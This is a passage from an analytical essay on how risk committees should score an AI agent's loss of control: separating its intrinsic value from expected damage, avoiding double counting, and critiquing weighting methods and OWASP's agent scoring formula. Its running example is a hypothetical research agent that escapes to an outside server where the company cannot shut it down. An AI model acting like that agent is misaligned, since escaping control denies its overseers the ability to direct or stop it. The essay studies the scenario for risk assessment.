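Only part of the fall from 14.1 to 3.9 corrects an error. About 4.4 points come from merging the collapses and cascades. The other 5.8 come from removing the lines for lock-in and marginalisation, and some of those points may return once the committee has scored the control lines.

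The figure of 3.9 is still rough. Averaging the ratings assumes that each step on the scale is the same size, so a real register should measure harm in deaths or money instead. The study also doesn't estimate how likely each collapse would be if people kept control, so nobody can subtract the collapses that would have happened anyway.

### Whether a structural fix deletes the intrinsic part

The operations director could object that these methods solve the problem by ignoring her view. Under the bow-tie rule, losing control has no severity of its own, so an escape that does no damage scores 0. A bow-tie of the nine-day escape would list the consequence as "nothing happens", which the UK Civil Aviation Authority advises analysts to leave out. A committee that adopted the rule would have decided that control matters only as a means, without considering any argument about domination or people's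 say in the future.

Her objection is right about a register that only forbids scoring the top event, but the committee can keep that rule and add a line on the right for what people lose when they lose control, as the control lines in the redrawn table do. ICAO's warning against confusing the top event with an outcome still applies, so the line should describe a loss to people, as an STPA loss does, rather than the state of a machine. A committee that thinks control is only a means can enter 0 in that line, so that the operations director can see the decision and dispute it.

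The security director might object that an assessor could score the new line while thinking of the hospitals, which would bring back the original problem. The register's layout can't prevent this. But the new line can list what to leave out, which the committee's original question did not, and a reviewer can ask assessors whether they followed that list.

### A rewritten register entry

The company's original row listed a severity of 4 for an agent that escapes and that nobody can stop. The version below uses the figures from the earlier worked example, in units of €10,000. The 10 units for control are still an assumption, which the committee would have to replace with a measured figure.

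| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The research agent runs on an outside machine and the company cannot shut it down |
| Chance in the coming year | 10% |
| Who loses control, over what, for how long | The company, over one agent, for about nine days |
| Loss scored for its own sake | The company cannot direct or stop work that is being done in its name: 10 units |
| Left out of that score | Hospital outages, other damage, staff distress (which has its own row), and fear of any of these |
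| Damage that the event makes more likely | Hospital outage, 1,000 units; the chance rises from 2% to 10%: 80 units |
| Severity if the event happens | 10 + 80 = 90 units |
| Expected severity | 10% × 90 = 9 units a year |
| Overlap with other rows | The hospital outage row already includes 8 of these 9 units, so do not add the two rows |
| Who gave the scores | Operations director for control, security director for damage; each answered alone |

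## Measuring the intrinsic part with the consequences held fixed

To replace the 10 units assumed for lost control with a measured figure, the committee needs a question that gives assessors no reason to think about the hospitals. It also needs a way to check whether they thought about the hospitals anyway.

### A paired question for the escape

Comparing a harmless escape with an ordinary accident puts a price on lost control only if nothing else differs between the two events. For the research agent, the question might read:

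- Event A: A copy of the agent runs for nine days on an outside server that has no network connection. The company cannot change the copy's instructions or shut it down until the ninth day.
- Event B: The same copy runs for the same nine days on the same server. The company can change its instructions or shut it down at any moment, but has no reason to do so before the ninth day. Separately, an ordinary accident costs the company a sum of money.
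- In both events, the chance of a hospital outage over the next year is 2%. The engineers spend the same hours on the case and repair the fault that let the copy out. Nobody else ever hears about it.
- How much would the accident have to cost for the two events to be equally bad?

The operations director might answer €100,000, or 10 units, while an assessor who thinks control matters only as a means should answer €0.

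The conditions that apply to both events keep other harms out of the assessor's answer. The fixed 2% removes the extra danger to the hospitals, and the secrecy removes damage to the company's reputation and most of the staff's distress. Repairing the fault matters because an escape is also evidence that the company's security is weak, so an assessor who hears of one may reasonably expect another, perhaps to a machine with a connection. Without the repair, her answer would partly reflect the harm she expects from that next escape.

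The form of the question also affects the answers. *A De-biased Direct Question Approach to Measuring Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2020) compares two ways of asking people what they would pay. If a researcher names a price and asks for a yes or no, the answers shift towards that price. If people name their own figure, the paper's model treats each answer as the true figure plus a shared bias and some random error. The researchers combine both sets of answers to estimate and remove the shared bias.

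The paired question requires assessors to name a figure. If they find that too hard, the committee could offer sums to accept or reject, but it should start different assessors at different sums. *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) recommends this kind of variety because people adjust too little from the first number they see.

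### Estimating the contamination

The committee's original question, "How bad is losing control?", is unguarded, meaning that it does not tell assessors to leave anything out. Suppose that an assessor answers it in money as well, and gives a score of s. Call her answer to the paired question g. If the paired question works, g equals v, and the contamination is:

λ = (s − g) ÷ c

If the unguarded answer is 50 units, the guarded answer is 10 and the consequence part is 80, then λ is (50 − 10) ÷ 80, or 0.5. The two directors might answer as follows.

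| Assessor | Unguarded answer (s) | Guarded answer (g) | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations director | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Security director | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 45 | 5 | 0.5 |

The average suggests an assessor who counts half of the danger, but neither director does that. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) likewise criticize earlier experiments on how people weight objectives for inferring individual biases from the averages of large groups. The committee should therefore calculate λ separately for each assessor.

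That requires each assessor to answer both questions. The unguarded question should come first, preferably some weeks earlier, because someone who has just read the paired question knows what the committee wants left out. The committee should also ask assessors how likely they think an outage is. If the security director believes that an escape adds twice as much danger as the committee thinks, he may answer 160 to the unguarded question. The formula then gives a λ of 2, but half of that comes from a disagreement about the facts.

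The guarded answer can be contaminated too. If an assessor still counts a tenth of the danger, she will answer 18 instead of 10. The committee will then set v 8 units too high and estimate λ at 0.4 instead of 0.5, so her unguarded answers will look better than they are.

The committee can check for this by asking the unguarded question about copies that could reach different numbers of machines. Suppose an assessor answers 10 for a copy that adds no danger, 50 for one that adds 80 units and 90 for one that adds 160. Each extra 80 units of danger raises her answer by 40, so λ is again 0.5, and v is 10, her answer for the copy that adds no danger. This check assumes that v is the same for all three copies. If its results differ from those of the paired question, either the guarded answer still includes some of the danger or the assessor thinks losing control of a better-connected agent is worse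 in itself.

A stricter test would use people whose values the researchers already know. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) trained people to evaluate outcomes by somebody else's values, then examined how well they could express those values through choices, ratings and matching. The paired question is a matching task, in which a person adjusts one amount until two options are equally good. Researchers could teach volunteers the values of an imaginary company for which v is 10, then check whether their answers to the question also give a v of 10.

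Once the committee has a guarded answer, it can enter that answer in the row without using λ. The estimate of λ is more useful as a warning about the register's older scores, whose assessors answered only one question.

### Swing weighting as a cross-check

Decision analysts often ask for weights instead of sums of money. According to Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, most analysts use simple methods such as swing weighting and check the results against a few trade-offs. In swing weighting, the assessor imagines that everything has gone as badly as the question allows and chooses which problem she would fix first. She gives that improvement 100 points and scores the others in proportion.

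For the escape, the worst case might be nine days without control and an unrelated accident that costs €200,000. If the operations director would rather undo the accident, she gives that improvement 100 points. If she then gives 50 points to regaining control, v is half of €200,000, or €100,000, which agrees with her answer to the paired question.

The committee should choose an accident of roughly the same size as the loss it is measuring. If it used the €10 million hospital outage for comparison, a v of €100,000 would deserve only 1 point. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, found that the method influences which numbers people use. With swing weighting, someone might answer 100, 90, 80 and 70, but with a method that starts from 10 points for the least important item, the same person might answer 10, 20, 40 and 70. An assessor who thinks in tens and wants to give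 control the lowest possible score will give it 10 points, which makes v €1 million, ten times too high.

People also pay too little attention to the sizes they are given. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) report experiments in which people adjusted their weights too little when the gap between the best and worst outcomes changed. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice*, describe a real decision about wind farms in which one person gave a one-point change in public acceptance, on a scale from 1 to 10, seven times as much weight as a €117 million difference in cost. An operations director who gives the same answer for nine hours without control as for nine days may likewise be expressing how much control matters to her in general. The committee can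 check for this by asking her about both durations.

### Evidence that scores for a means run high

The closest experimental evidence on contamination comes from a study of pollution. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) asked people to judge ways of controlling pollution under two descriptions. Both gave the cost, along with either the amount of illness the pollution would cause or the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. The researchers compared the weight people gave to emissions with the weight expected utility theory prescribed.

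Nearly everyone gave emissions too much weight. The bias was large enough to substantially affect a simulated policy decision. Fischer and colleagues tested three explanations: that people rely on a best guess about the illness, that they think of the worst case, and that they fall back on a general sense of how important each objective is. The last explanation fitted the results far better than the others.

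In a risk register, loss of control corresponds to the emissions, and the hospital outage corresponds to the illness. If assessors behave like the people in the experiment, the security director will score an escape by how much he cares about AI safety, instead of working out that it adds 80 units of danger. His score may be well above 80. His λ would then be more than 1, so adding the consequence part could more than double the total.

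The comparison has two weaknesses. Some participants may have disliked emissions for reasons other than illness, such as damage to forests. If so, part of the extra weight reflected a value that the illness figures left out, much as the operations director's score reflects something besides the hospitals. The experiment also did not ask people to judge emissions with illness held fixed, so it does not show whether that question would have corrected their answers.

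Later research has added little. In their review of biases, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt cite only this experiment as evidence that people overweight indirect measures. Marttunen and colleagues suggest that the same bias may help explain why environmental objectives got more weight than economic ones in the real decisions they studied (0.38 against 0.22 on average), but they could not test that explanation. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that unguarded scores for loss of control are too high, but the experiment gives no value for λ that a committee could use.

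### How dividing a risk changes its weight

A register that gives lost control its own line may inflate the total in another way, even if no assessor is thinking of the hospitals. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives, divided into three, four, five or six parts. The more finely an objective was divided, the more total weight it received. The effect appeared with several methods, though it was somewhat weaker when people judged whole options instead of separate parts. Weber and colleagues think people give more weight to things spelled out for them.

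Suppose assessors divide 100 points among a company's risks and give 30 to the escape. If the committee splits the escape into "lost control" and "danger to hospitals", the assessors might give 20 to each, raising the escape's total to 40 although nobody had learned anything about it. This error differs from contamination because it can happen even when each score covers only its own subject.

Other researchers have replicated the effect, but it is less regular than the first results suggested. Marttunen and colleagues report that all the experiments on splitting in their review found a difference between divided and undivided objectives. But when Pöyhönen looked at individuals instead of averages, dividing an objective sometimes lowered its weight.

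Training may help some people. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested whether instruction could remove the bias in a real decision about regulating a system of lakes and rivers. Most of the university students avoided it, but nearly all the local residents gave an objective more weight the more parts it had. Marttunen and colleagues report that some of the students treated the task as a calculation exercise in which the aim was to keep the bias small. That makes the students' success less encouraging, since a risk committee may have more in common with the residents.

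The layout of a register can also shift weights in the other direction. Marttunen and colleagues examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, most of which used a method in which people first weight the main headings and then divide each heading's weight among the lines below it. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, the average line under the heading with the fewest lines got more weight than the average line under the heading with the most. If a register has one line under its control heading and six under its damage heading, this method will tend to favour control.

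*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a statistical correction that assumes people start by giving every item under a heading the same weight and then adjust too little. Marttunen and colleagues found no sign of a pull towards equal weights in the real decisions they studied, where the lowest weight for a main heading averaged 0.15 and the highest averaged 0.43. The correction may therefore not suit every committee.

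Pöyhönen traces many of these biases to two sources. People choose numbers that express only a ranking, and the weights must add up to a fixed total, so changing one affects the rest. The paired question avoids the second problem because assessors do not divide a fixed number of points. They may still pick a round figure that means little more than "quite bad", which is a reason to check it with a swing weight.

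### What people pay to keep control

Economists have used a similar approach to test whether people value control apart from what it gets them. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. The researchers separately asked them how likely each person was to answer correctly. Given those beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions. Participants actually did so in 64.9%.

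The average participant gave up 8% to 15% of a bet's expected earnings to control the result. On a bet worth €10 on average, that is 80 cents to €1.50.

Asking about beliefs separately was essential. In a 2012 version of *The Control Premium*, participants were 20% more likely to bet on themselves than people who wanted only money and judged their chances accurately. Only 34% of that difference had to come from a desire for control, and overconfidence could explain at least some of the rest. A researcher who took the whole difference as the value of control might have overstated that value about threefold. A risk committee makes a similar mistake when it treats an unguarded score as v.

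*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) came even closer to the paired question. Participants could make a decision themselves or hand it to someone else, and they stated the terms that would make the two options equally attractive. Each option led to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. The researchers later offered participants the same two gambles with no decision attached and measured what sure sum each gamble was worth to them.

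If people wanted the right to decide only for the money, the two gambles should have been worth the same. For most participants, the gamble from giving up the decision was worth more, so they had demanded extra money to give up that right. Bartling and colleagues conclude that a large majority valued the right to decide beyond its practical benefit.

Overconfidence does not seem to fully explain such results. In *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016), participants had all the information they needed to earn the most money, but still paid to control their own payoff. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis, reports that people who valued decision rights for their own sake also tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination and, when they stood to lose money, to dislike interference by others.

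These experiments are good evidence against the claim that people want control only for what it gets them, but they do not give a figure for loss of control of an AI system. The stakes were small, and participants were deciding about their own payoffs. They also chose whether to give up control, and in the experiments by Owens and colleagues and by Bartling and colleagues, it would have gone to another person. In the escape, a company loses control of a machine against its will. The engineers' pay does not depend on it, and they can still run their own lives.

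A committee therefore has no basis for setting v at 8% to 15% of the €10 million hospital outage, or €800,000 to €1.5 million. The permanent takeover is closer to the experiments in one respect, because it deprives people of decisions about their own lives. But nobody can infer from a quiz how much humanity's continued self-government would be worth to it. The experiments also measure what people want, so the wish for control could still be only a learned habit.

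### What courts award for lost control over data

Courts in Europe have had to decide how much compensation to award for a different kind of loss of control, that of people over their personal data, in cases where nobody has proved that the data were misused. In 2021, data on about 533 million Facebook users appeared online. People had collected them by exploiting a feature that matched phone numbers to profiles. A German user sued Facebook's owner, Meta, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

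On 18 November 2024, in case VI ZR 10/24, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that even a brief loss of control over personal data can itself be compensable damage. The claimant did not have to prove that anyone had misused his data or that he had suffered any other noticeable harm. The judges sent the case back to a lower court and indicated that about €100 could be appropriate for the loss of control alone. Someone who also proved psychological harm could receive more.

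That sum looks like a v of €100, with distress counted separately. Under the court's guidance, judges setting the sum should consider how long the loss of control lasted, how many people could see the data and whether the user could regain control, for example by changing his phone number. These factors describe the loss of control itself. But judges should also consider how sensitive the data are, which affects how much damage a criminal could do with them. An award that rises with sensitivity may therefore include some of the risk of that damage.

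The EU Court of Justice had ruled on 4 October 2024, in case C-200/23, after Bulgaria's commercial register put a woman's personal data online. It held that losing control of data for a limited time can be enough for compensation if the person shows that she actually suffered damage, however slight. She does not have to prove further tangible consequences. This is more cautious than the German ruling, because it leaves room to argue that the claimant must show something besides the lost control. In September 2025, in case C-655/23, the same court held that fear or annoyance caused by a loss of control can also count, if the claimant proves the feelings and their negative consequences. An assessor would record those feelings under distress.

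The UK Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Lloyd v Google* in 2021. Richard Lloyd sued on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked without their consent. He sought the same sum for each of them, without proving what any individual had suffered. The court held that the Data Protection Act 1998 allowed compensation for financial or other material damage, or for distress, but not for a breach alone.

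The judges were interpreting a statute that Parliament has since replaced, so their ruling does not show that loss of control is harmless. They accepted that people can receive damages for loss of control under a separate rule of English law against the misuse of private information. In August 2025, in *Farley v Paymaster*, the Court of Appeal considered claims by police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses. It held that a well-founded fear of misuse can justify compensation under data-protection law, though this still compensates people for their fear rather than for the loss of control alone.

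None of these sums can serve as v for a runaway agent, because courts also have to decide who should pay and what a statute permits. The German court's treatment of later misuse is more useful to a risk committee. It allowed the user to ask for a declaration that Meta must pay for future damage. If a criminal later used the leaked number to cheat him out of €2,000, he could claim that amount then, provided that he could prove the connection. The €100 would not have to cover the fraud in advance. A committee cannot wait, because it has to rank the escape before anyone knows whether the hospitals will lose power. It must therefore enter the 80 units now, as a forecast.

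## Adding the two parts with weights, discounts or extra levels

A committee that has asked the paired question can add the answer to the consequence part. If it has only older scores, collected without a guard against double counting, it may try to correct them by formula rather than ask everyone again. The formula might discount the control score, add a severity level for lost control, or apply a multiplier for the agent's autonomy.

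### Four tests for a combining rule

The correct total is v + c, and four tests follow from it.

- **Inflation:** if v is 0, the total should equal c. For someone who values control only as a means, the research agent's escape should score 80.
- **Harmless loss:** if v is above 0, losing control should score something even when it adds no danger. With v at 10, the copy on the disconnected server should score 10.
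- **Probability:** the total should rise when damage becomes more likely. If the chance of a hospital outage after an escape were 20% instead of 10%, c would be 180 and the total 190.
- **Splitting:** the total should stay the same when someone merely divides an entry. If the committee replaces its hospital line with one line for northern hospitals and one for southern hospitals, at 40 units each, the escape should still score 90.

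The security director cares most about the inflation test, and the operations director cares most about the harmless-loss test. A committee can require both tests without deciding which director is right.

A second invented agent helps to compare the rules. It books the company's meetings and has access to very little, so its escape would raise the chance of a hospital outage only from 2% to 2.8%, which makes c equal to 8 units. If losing control of it is as bad in itself as losing control of the first agent, v is 10 and the correct total is 18.

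### Plain addition

Adding the two scores passes all four tests if λ is 0, but fails the inflation test if the score is unguarded. For example, an assessor who gives lost control no value of its own might still score it 40 by counting half of the danger to the hospitals. The total is then 120 instead of 80.

The total also rises too steeply with the probability of damage. When the chance of an outage after an escape goes from 10% to 20%, the total should rise by 100 units. If the control score already includes half of the expected damage, it rises by another 50, so the total in the register rises by 150.

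The committee should enter the control score once for each event, because an escape happens once however many hospitals it endangers. If the northern and southern hospitals have separate rows and each row includes 10 units for lost control, the escape scores 100 instead of 90, and addition fails the splitting test. Even with a single entry, people may give more weight to a risk because the register lists its parts separately, and no rule for adding the scores can undo that.

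### A fixed discount on the control score

Suppose the committee accepts that its control scores are too high and multiplies each of them by a fixed weight, w, before adding the consequence part. The weighted score should equal the intrinsic part, so w × s = v. Since an unguarded score is v + λc, the correct weight is:

w = v ÷ (v + λc)

For the research agent, with λ at 0.5, the control score is 50 and the correct weight is 10 ÷ 50, or 0.2. This gives the correct total, 0.2 × 50 + 80 = 90.

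For the meeting agent, the same λ gives a control score of 14 and a correct weight of 10 ÷ 14, or about 0.71. If the committee applies 0.2 there too, it gets 2.8 + 8 = 10.8 instead of 18. An ordinary accident scored at 15 would rank above the meeting agent's escape, when it should rank below. Using 0.71 for both agents would give the research agent about 116 instead of 90. No single weight works for both, because the double-counted share of the control score grows with the danger.

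A discount most distorts the scores that need no correction. The disconnected copy adds no danger, so its control score of 10 is already right, but a weight of 0.2 cuts it to 2.

Subtraction works better if assessors count the same share of the danger in every row. The committee subtracts λc from each control score and then adds c. The table compares the rules for an assessor whose λ is always 0.5. In the last column, the assessor gives lost control no value of its own.

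| Rule | Research agent | Meeting agent | Disconnected copy | Research agent, v = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct total | 90 | 18 | 10 | 80 |
| Plain addition | 130 | 22 | 10 | 120 |
| Control score × 0.2, plus c | 90 | 10.8 | 2 | 88 |
| Control score − 0.5c, plus c | 90 | 18 | 10 | 80 |

Subtraction gave perfect results only because λ was constant. But an assessor who scores by general importance, as people seemed to do in the pollution experiment, might give both agents a control score of 50, because she cares equally about AI safety in each case. Subtraction would then give the meeting agent 50 − 4 + 8 = 54, three times the correct total.

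A more basic problem with the discount is that a committee needs v to calculate the correct weight, and if it knows v, it can enter v directly instead of using a weight.

### An extra severity level

A committee whose register uses levels might decide to raise the severity by one level whenever people lose control. On a scale whose levels stand for amounts, this multiplies the severity. The correct multiplier, m, turns the consequence part into the full total, so m × c = v + c and:

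m = 1 + v ÷ c

That is 1.125 for the research agent and 2.25 for the meeting agent. Each level on the invented euro scale stands for ten times as much as the level below, so an extra level would turn the research agent's 80 units into 800.

The six-level scale of Wisakanto and colleagues has even larger steps. They do not propose adding a level for lost control, but their thresholds for deaths show how much an extra level would add. The last column gives the number of further deaths that the lost control would have to equal to justify the extra level.

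| Severity raised | Deaths before | Deaths after | Multiplier | Implied value of lost control, in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 to 2 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Level 2 to 3 | 20 | 700 | 35 | 680 |
| Level 3 to 4 | 700 | 40,000 | 57 | 39,300 |
| Level 4 to 5 | 40,000 | 3.5 million | 87.5 | 3.46 million |
| Level 5 to 6 | 3.5 million | 500 million | 143 | 496.5 million |

Under this rule, losing control is as bad as 19 deaths when it accompanies a car crash and nearly half a billion deaths when it accompanies a world war. Control may matter more in a larger catastrophe, since people then have more reason to intervene. That could justify a higher v for the larger event, but it is hard to see how it could justify one 26 million times as high.

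The size of the increase also depends on which kind of harm the assessor uses. The step from level 5 to level 6 multiplies deaths by 143 but financial damage only by about 11, from $35 trillion to $400 trillion. On the five-level scale that Saeri and colleagues gave their experts, level 4 starts at $100 million in financial losses. In the version published by MIT FutureTech, level 5 starts at $100 billion, so an extra level there multiplies the minimum loss by 1,000.

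The effect on the final rating is just as uneven. In the earlier example of worldwide cyberattacks (severity level 4, a 1 in 500 chance), an extra severity level raises the risk level from 6 to 7, as much as if the attacks had become ten times more likely. If their chance were 1 in 5 million, the extra level would raise the risk level from 3 to 5, as much as if the attacks had become about a thousand times more likely. Disempowerment is the clearest case of lost control, but it would get no increase because it is already at the top severity level.

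The rule fails the inflation test because it raises the level even for someone who thinks v is 0 and so should not raise it. It also fails the splitting test. A single row with 40,000 deaths would go from level 4 to level 5, which starts at 3.5 million. If the committee divided the same deaths equally between two rows, each would go from level 3 to level 4, which starts at 40,000, so the two thresholds would add up to only 80,000. Broad levels cause some of this discrepancy even without the rule, but the rule makes it much larger.

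### Multipliers for autonomy

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, maintains the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) for flaws in AI agents. Its published formula raises severity for features such as autonomy. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*.

An AIVSS score starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of scoring systems, lists what goes into the CVSS base score: how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw, the impact on the flawed system and the impact on subsequent systems. OWASP then adds an uplift for the features of the agent:

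uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The assessor gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to each factor, including acting without human approval, access to powerful tools, memory that lasts between sessions, and coordination with other agents. The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default, and the mitigation factor is 1 unless the assessor can show that safeguards work. The uplift closes part of the gap between the base score and 10, so the result cannot exceed 10.

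Some factors count the impact a second time. OWASP tells assessors to judge the impact on subsequent systems by everything the agent can reach through its tools, delegation to other agents and communication with them. The assessor then scores tools and coordination again as factors. In one of OWASP's worked examples, a malicious message passes through a customer-service agent and crashes the agents behind it. The base score of 7.1 already reflects the crashed agents, yet coordination gets the full 1 point because the failure spreads across several agents. Tools get 0.5. The final score is 9.4, or "critical", but would be 8.9, or "high", without those two factors.

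Another example is agents whose logs are missing or wrong. The missing logs are the only impact in the base score of 5.3, and they also receive a full point for opacity. The final score is 8.3, but would be 7.8 without that point.

OWASP's defence is that autonomy, tools and memory let the same technical flaw do more damage, which is a good reason to score a flaw in an agent higher than the same flaw in a passive reporting tool. Opacity could also matter in the crash example because it makes the failure harder to trace, and the impact scores don't cover traceability. The overlap is therefore partial. It arises because assessors have already included everything the agent can reach, as instructed.

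The factors do not measure the intrinsic part either. An agent can act without approval while its owner can still stop it at any moment. None of the ten factors measures whether anyone can shut the agent down, although a reliable off switch could count as a mitigation. Suppose an assessor gives a harmless flaw a base score of 0 and the agent's features add up to 6.5. The formula returns 6.3. If only damage matters, the correct score is 0, so the formula fails the inflation test. The score for a harmless case mainly reflects the kind of agent involved, whether or not anyone has lost control of it.

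The formula also gives little weight to damage when an agent has most of the ten features. If the features add up to 9.5, a flaw with a base score of 2 ends at 9.4 and one with a base score of 9 ends at 9.9, both rated "critical". OWASP presents large uplifts as a sign that the agent's features are the main source of risk, and advises companies to restrict the agent's tools or increase oversight before patching the flaw. That advice may be sensible, but a large uplift is not independent evidence for it, because the formula makes the base score matter less as the feature total rises.

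Version 0.5 averaged the base score and the sum of the factors, then applied the same kinds of adjustment for threats and safeguards. OWASP's example of an attacker who slowly shifts an assistant's goals has a base score of 2.1 and factors that add up to 6.5. The average is 4.3, while version 0.8 gives 7.1. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) used version 0.5 to rank 48 threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. It counted unpredictable behaviour only if a decision by the model helped the attack succeed, and self-modification only if the agent could change itself while running. This stops irrelevant features from raising a score, but a relevant feature can still count an impact already included in the base score. To prevent that, an assessor would have to check each factor against the reasons for the base score.

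The overlap can also come from how impact is defined. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a risk score for AI agents in banks. An agent gets the maximum impact score of 10 if it can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation. It also gets a separate autonomy score from 1 to 5, based on how closely people oversee its actions. Requiring a person to approve every trade would therefore lower both scores.

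Narayanan and Nagaraj deal more successfully with another kind of inflation, in which a simple sum over an agent's tools lets a long list of minor tools dominate its score. They cap the total for tools and prove that adding tools cannot by itself move an agent into a higher risk tier. The cap also limits the effect of splitting one tool into several entries, though splitting can still change the tool score below the cap.

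### Multipliers for persistence

Multiplying the consequence part by how long people lack control is right only when that part is a daily rate. If each day without control added 8.9 units of expected damage, nine days would add about 80. But the 80 units in the worked example already cover the whole escape, so multiplying them by nine would give 720 and count the duration twice.

The degrees in *The Loss of Control Playbook* already combine severity with persistence, so a committee that took its severity scores from them and then multiplied by persistence would count persistence twice.

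Duration can also affect the intrinsic part, since nine days without control may be worse in themselves than nine hours. The committee should ask about this effect directly, because it has no reason to assume that v and c grow at the same rate.

### An allowance for damage that nobody can estimate

The best argument for deliberately raising the score is that the consequence part omits harms nobody foresaw. The committee counted hospital outages because it thought of them, but an agent that nobody can stop might also do damage that nobody listed. Leaving that damage out amounts to estimating it at 0, which is almost certainly too low. People who can stop a system can limit even the harms they didn't foresee, so an extra 40 units for losing control could be a reasonable guess at the unlisted damage, even if assessors call it a score for control.

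Some designers of risk scores make similar allowances. Wisakanto and colleagues call for "ample buffer" in the assessed risk to cover dangers that nobody has recognised or understood. OWASP lets even strong safeguards reduce a score by at most a third, on the grounds that AI agents can behave in ways that tested safeguards do not cover.

The argument is a good one for including the missing damage, but it does not make that damage part of v. The security director could accept every step of it and still think that losing control is harmless in itself. The 40 units belong with the consequences, in an entry of their own, which we can call u:

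total = v + c + u

With v at 10, c at 80 and u at 40, the total is 130, the same as the half-contaminated score, so the committee needs to label the allowance. Readers can then see that 40 units are a guess about unlisted damage, and can challenge that guess without also disputing the value of control. OWASP labels its limit as provisional and open to revision as companies report how well their safeguards work. Its uplift is harder to see, because companies must report the final score but may leave out the uplift.

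The allowance also needs a range. If the committee thinks u could be anywhere from 0 to 200, the escape scores between 90 and 290. The cyberattack by outside criminals, which is equally likely, scores 120, so it ranks above the escape only if u is below 30. The committee can then debate whether the unlisted damage exceeds €300,000, instead of using an arbitrary extra level to set the order. The cyberattack may have unforeseen effects too, so the committee should give it an allowance by the same standard.

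A range also makes the allowance depend on the agent. For the disconnected copy, u should be close to 0, while for a far more capable system with wide access it might be much larger than c. An extra level or a large multiplier could be about right for such a system, but the committee would have to defend the amount as an estimate of damage. The committee should also avoid adding caution twice. Under the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, assessors who still disagree after discussion keep the highest risk estimate to avoid underestimating the danger. If each assessor has already included a buffer, the final figure contains two safety margins for the same uncertainty.

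Finally, the committee should reduce the allowance as it learns more. Suppose it set aside 25 of the 40 units for possible attacks on banks, and a later study puts the expected damage from those attacks at 25 units. The committee moves the 25 units from u to c, so the allowance falls to 15 and the total stays at 130. If the 40 units had been included in a control score of 50 without being listed separately, the committee would not know to subtract 25 from that score. It would add the 25 units for banks to the existing 130, and the escape would score 155.

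## Taking the highest score, using thresholds, or reporting two columns

A committee that doesn't trust its control scores can avoid adding them to its damage scores. It can keep only the larger of the two, check whether an event crosses any one of several thresholds, or report both scores side by side without a total. All three approaches lose information that a correct sum would keep.

### Why the highest score does not inflate

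Let s be the control score in the register, which equals v + λc, and let h be the larger of s and c. If v and c are not negative and λ lies between 0 and 1, h is at most the correct total, v + c, and at least half of it.

- **Upper limit:** λc is at most c, so s is at most v + c. The consequence part c is also at most v + c. Whichever of the two is larger, h is at most v + c.
- **Lower limit:** s is at least v, so h is at least as large as v and at least as large as c. Twice h is therefore at least v + c.

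For the research agent, v is 10 and c is 80, so the correct total is 90. With a clean control score of 10, the rule gives 80. With a half-contaminated score of 50, the rule still gives 80, while plain addition gives 130. With a fully contaminated score of 90, the rule gives the correct total of 90.

Contamination improves the worst case for taking the highest score. The highest score, h, is at least v + λc and at least c, so h + (1 − λ)h is at least v + c, the correct total. h is therefore never less than 1 ÷ (2 − λ) of the correct total. That fraction is a half when λ is 0, two-thirds when λ is 0.5, and 1 when λ is 1.

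The upper limit fails if λ is above 1. An assessor who scores the worst outcome without allowing for its probability would answer 1,010 for the research agent, and the rule would keep that score. The pollution experiment suggests that people may sometimes overshoot like this, though by less. The limit can also fail if c is negative, which happens when losing control prevents damage, as a takeover by a good AI government might.

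Taking the highest score leaves out the smaller part of the harm. The meeting agent, whose v is 10 and c is 8, should score 18 but scores only 10 if its control score is clean. The rule passes the inflation and harmless-loss tests, but it passes the probability test only when damage is the larger part. The meeting agent's expected damage could rise from 0 to 10 units without changing its score.

Taking the highest score fails the splitting test. If the committee lists northern and southern hospitals on separate lines, at 40 units each, the highest of 10, 40 and 40 is 40, less than half of the correct total. The committee has to add up all the damage before comparing it with the control score.

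The highest score is more useful alongside the plain sum because, under the same conditions, the correct total always lies between the two, h and s + c. For the half-contaminated research agent, the range is 80 to 130. An equally likely accident with 60 units of harm certainly ranks below the escape, and one with 150 certainly ranks above it. The cyberattack, at 120, falls inside the range, so the committee can't rank it against the escape until it asks the paired question.

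Taking the highest score also works with levels, which a committee cannot add, provided that level 4 for control is as bad as level 4 for damage. If each level starts at ten times the amount of the one below, the result is at most one level too low, because the correct total is at most twice the larger part. The research agent's two parts, €100,000 and €800,000, both fall in level 2 of the invented euro scale, and so does their sum.

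### The nuclear event scale

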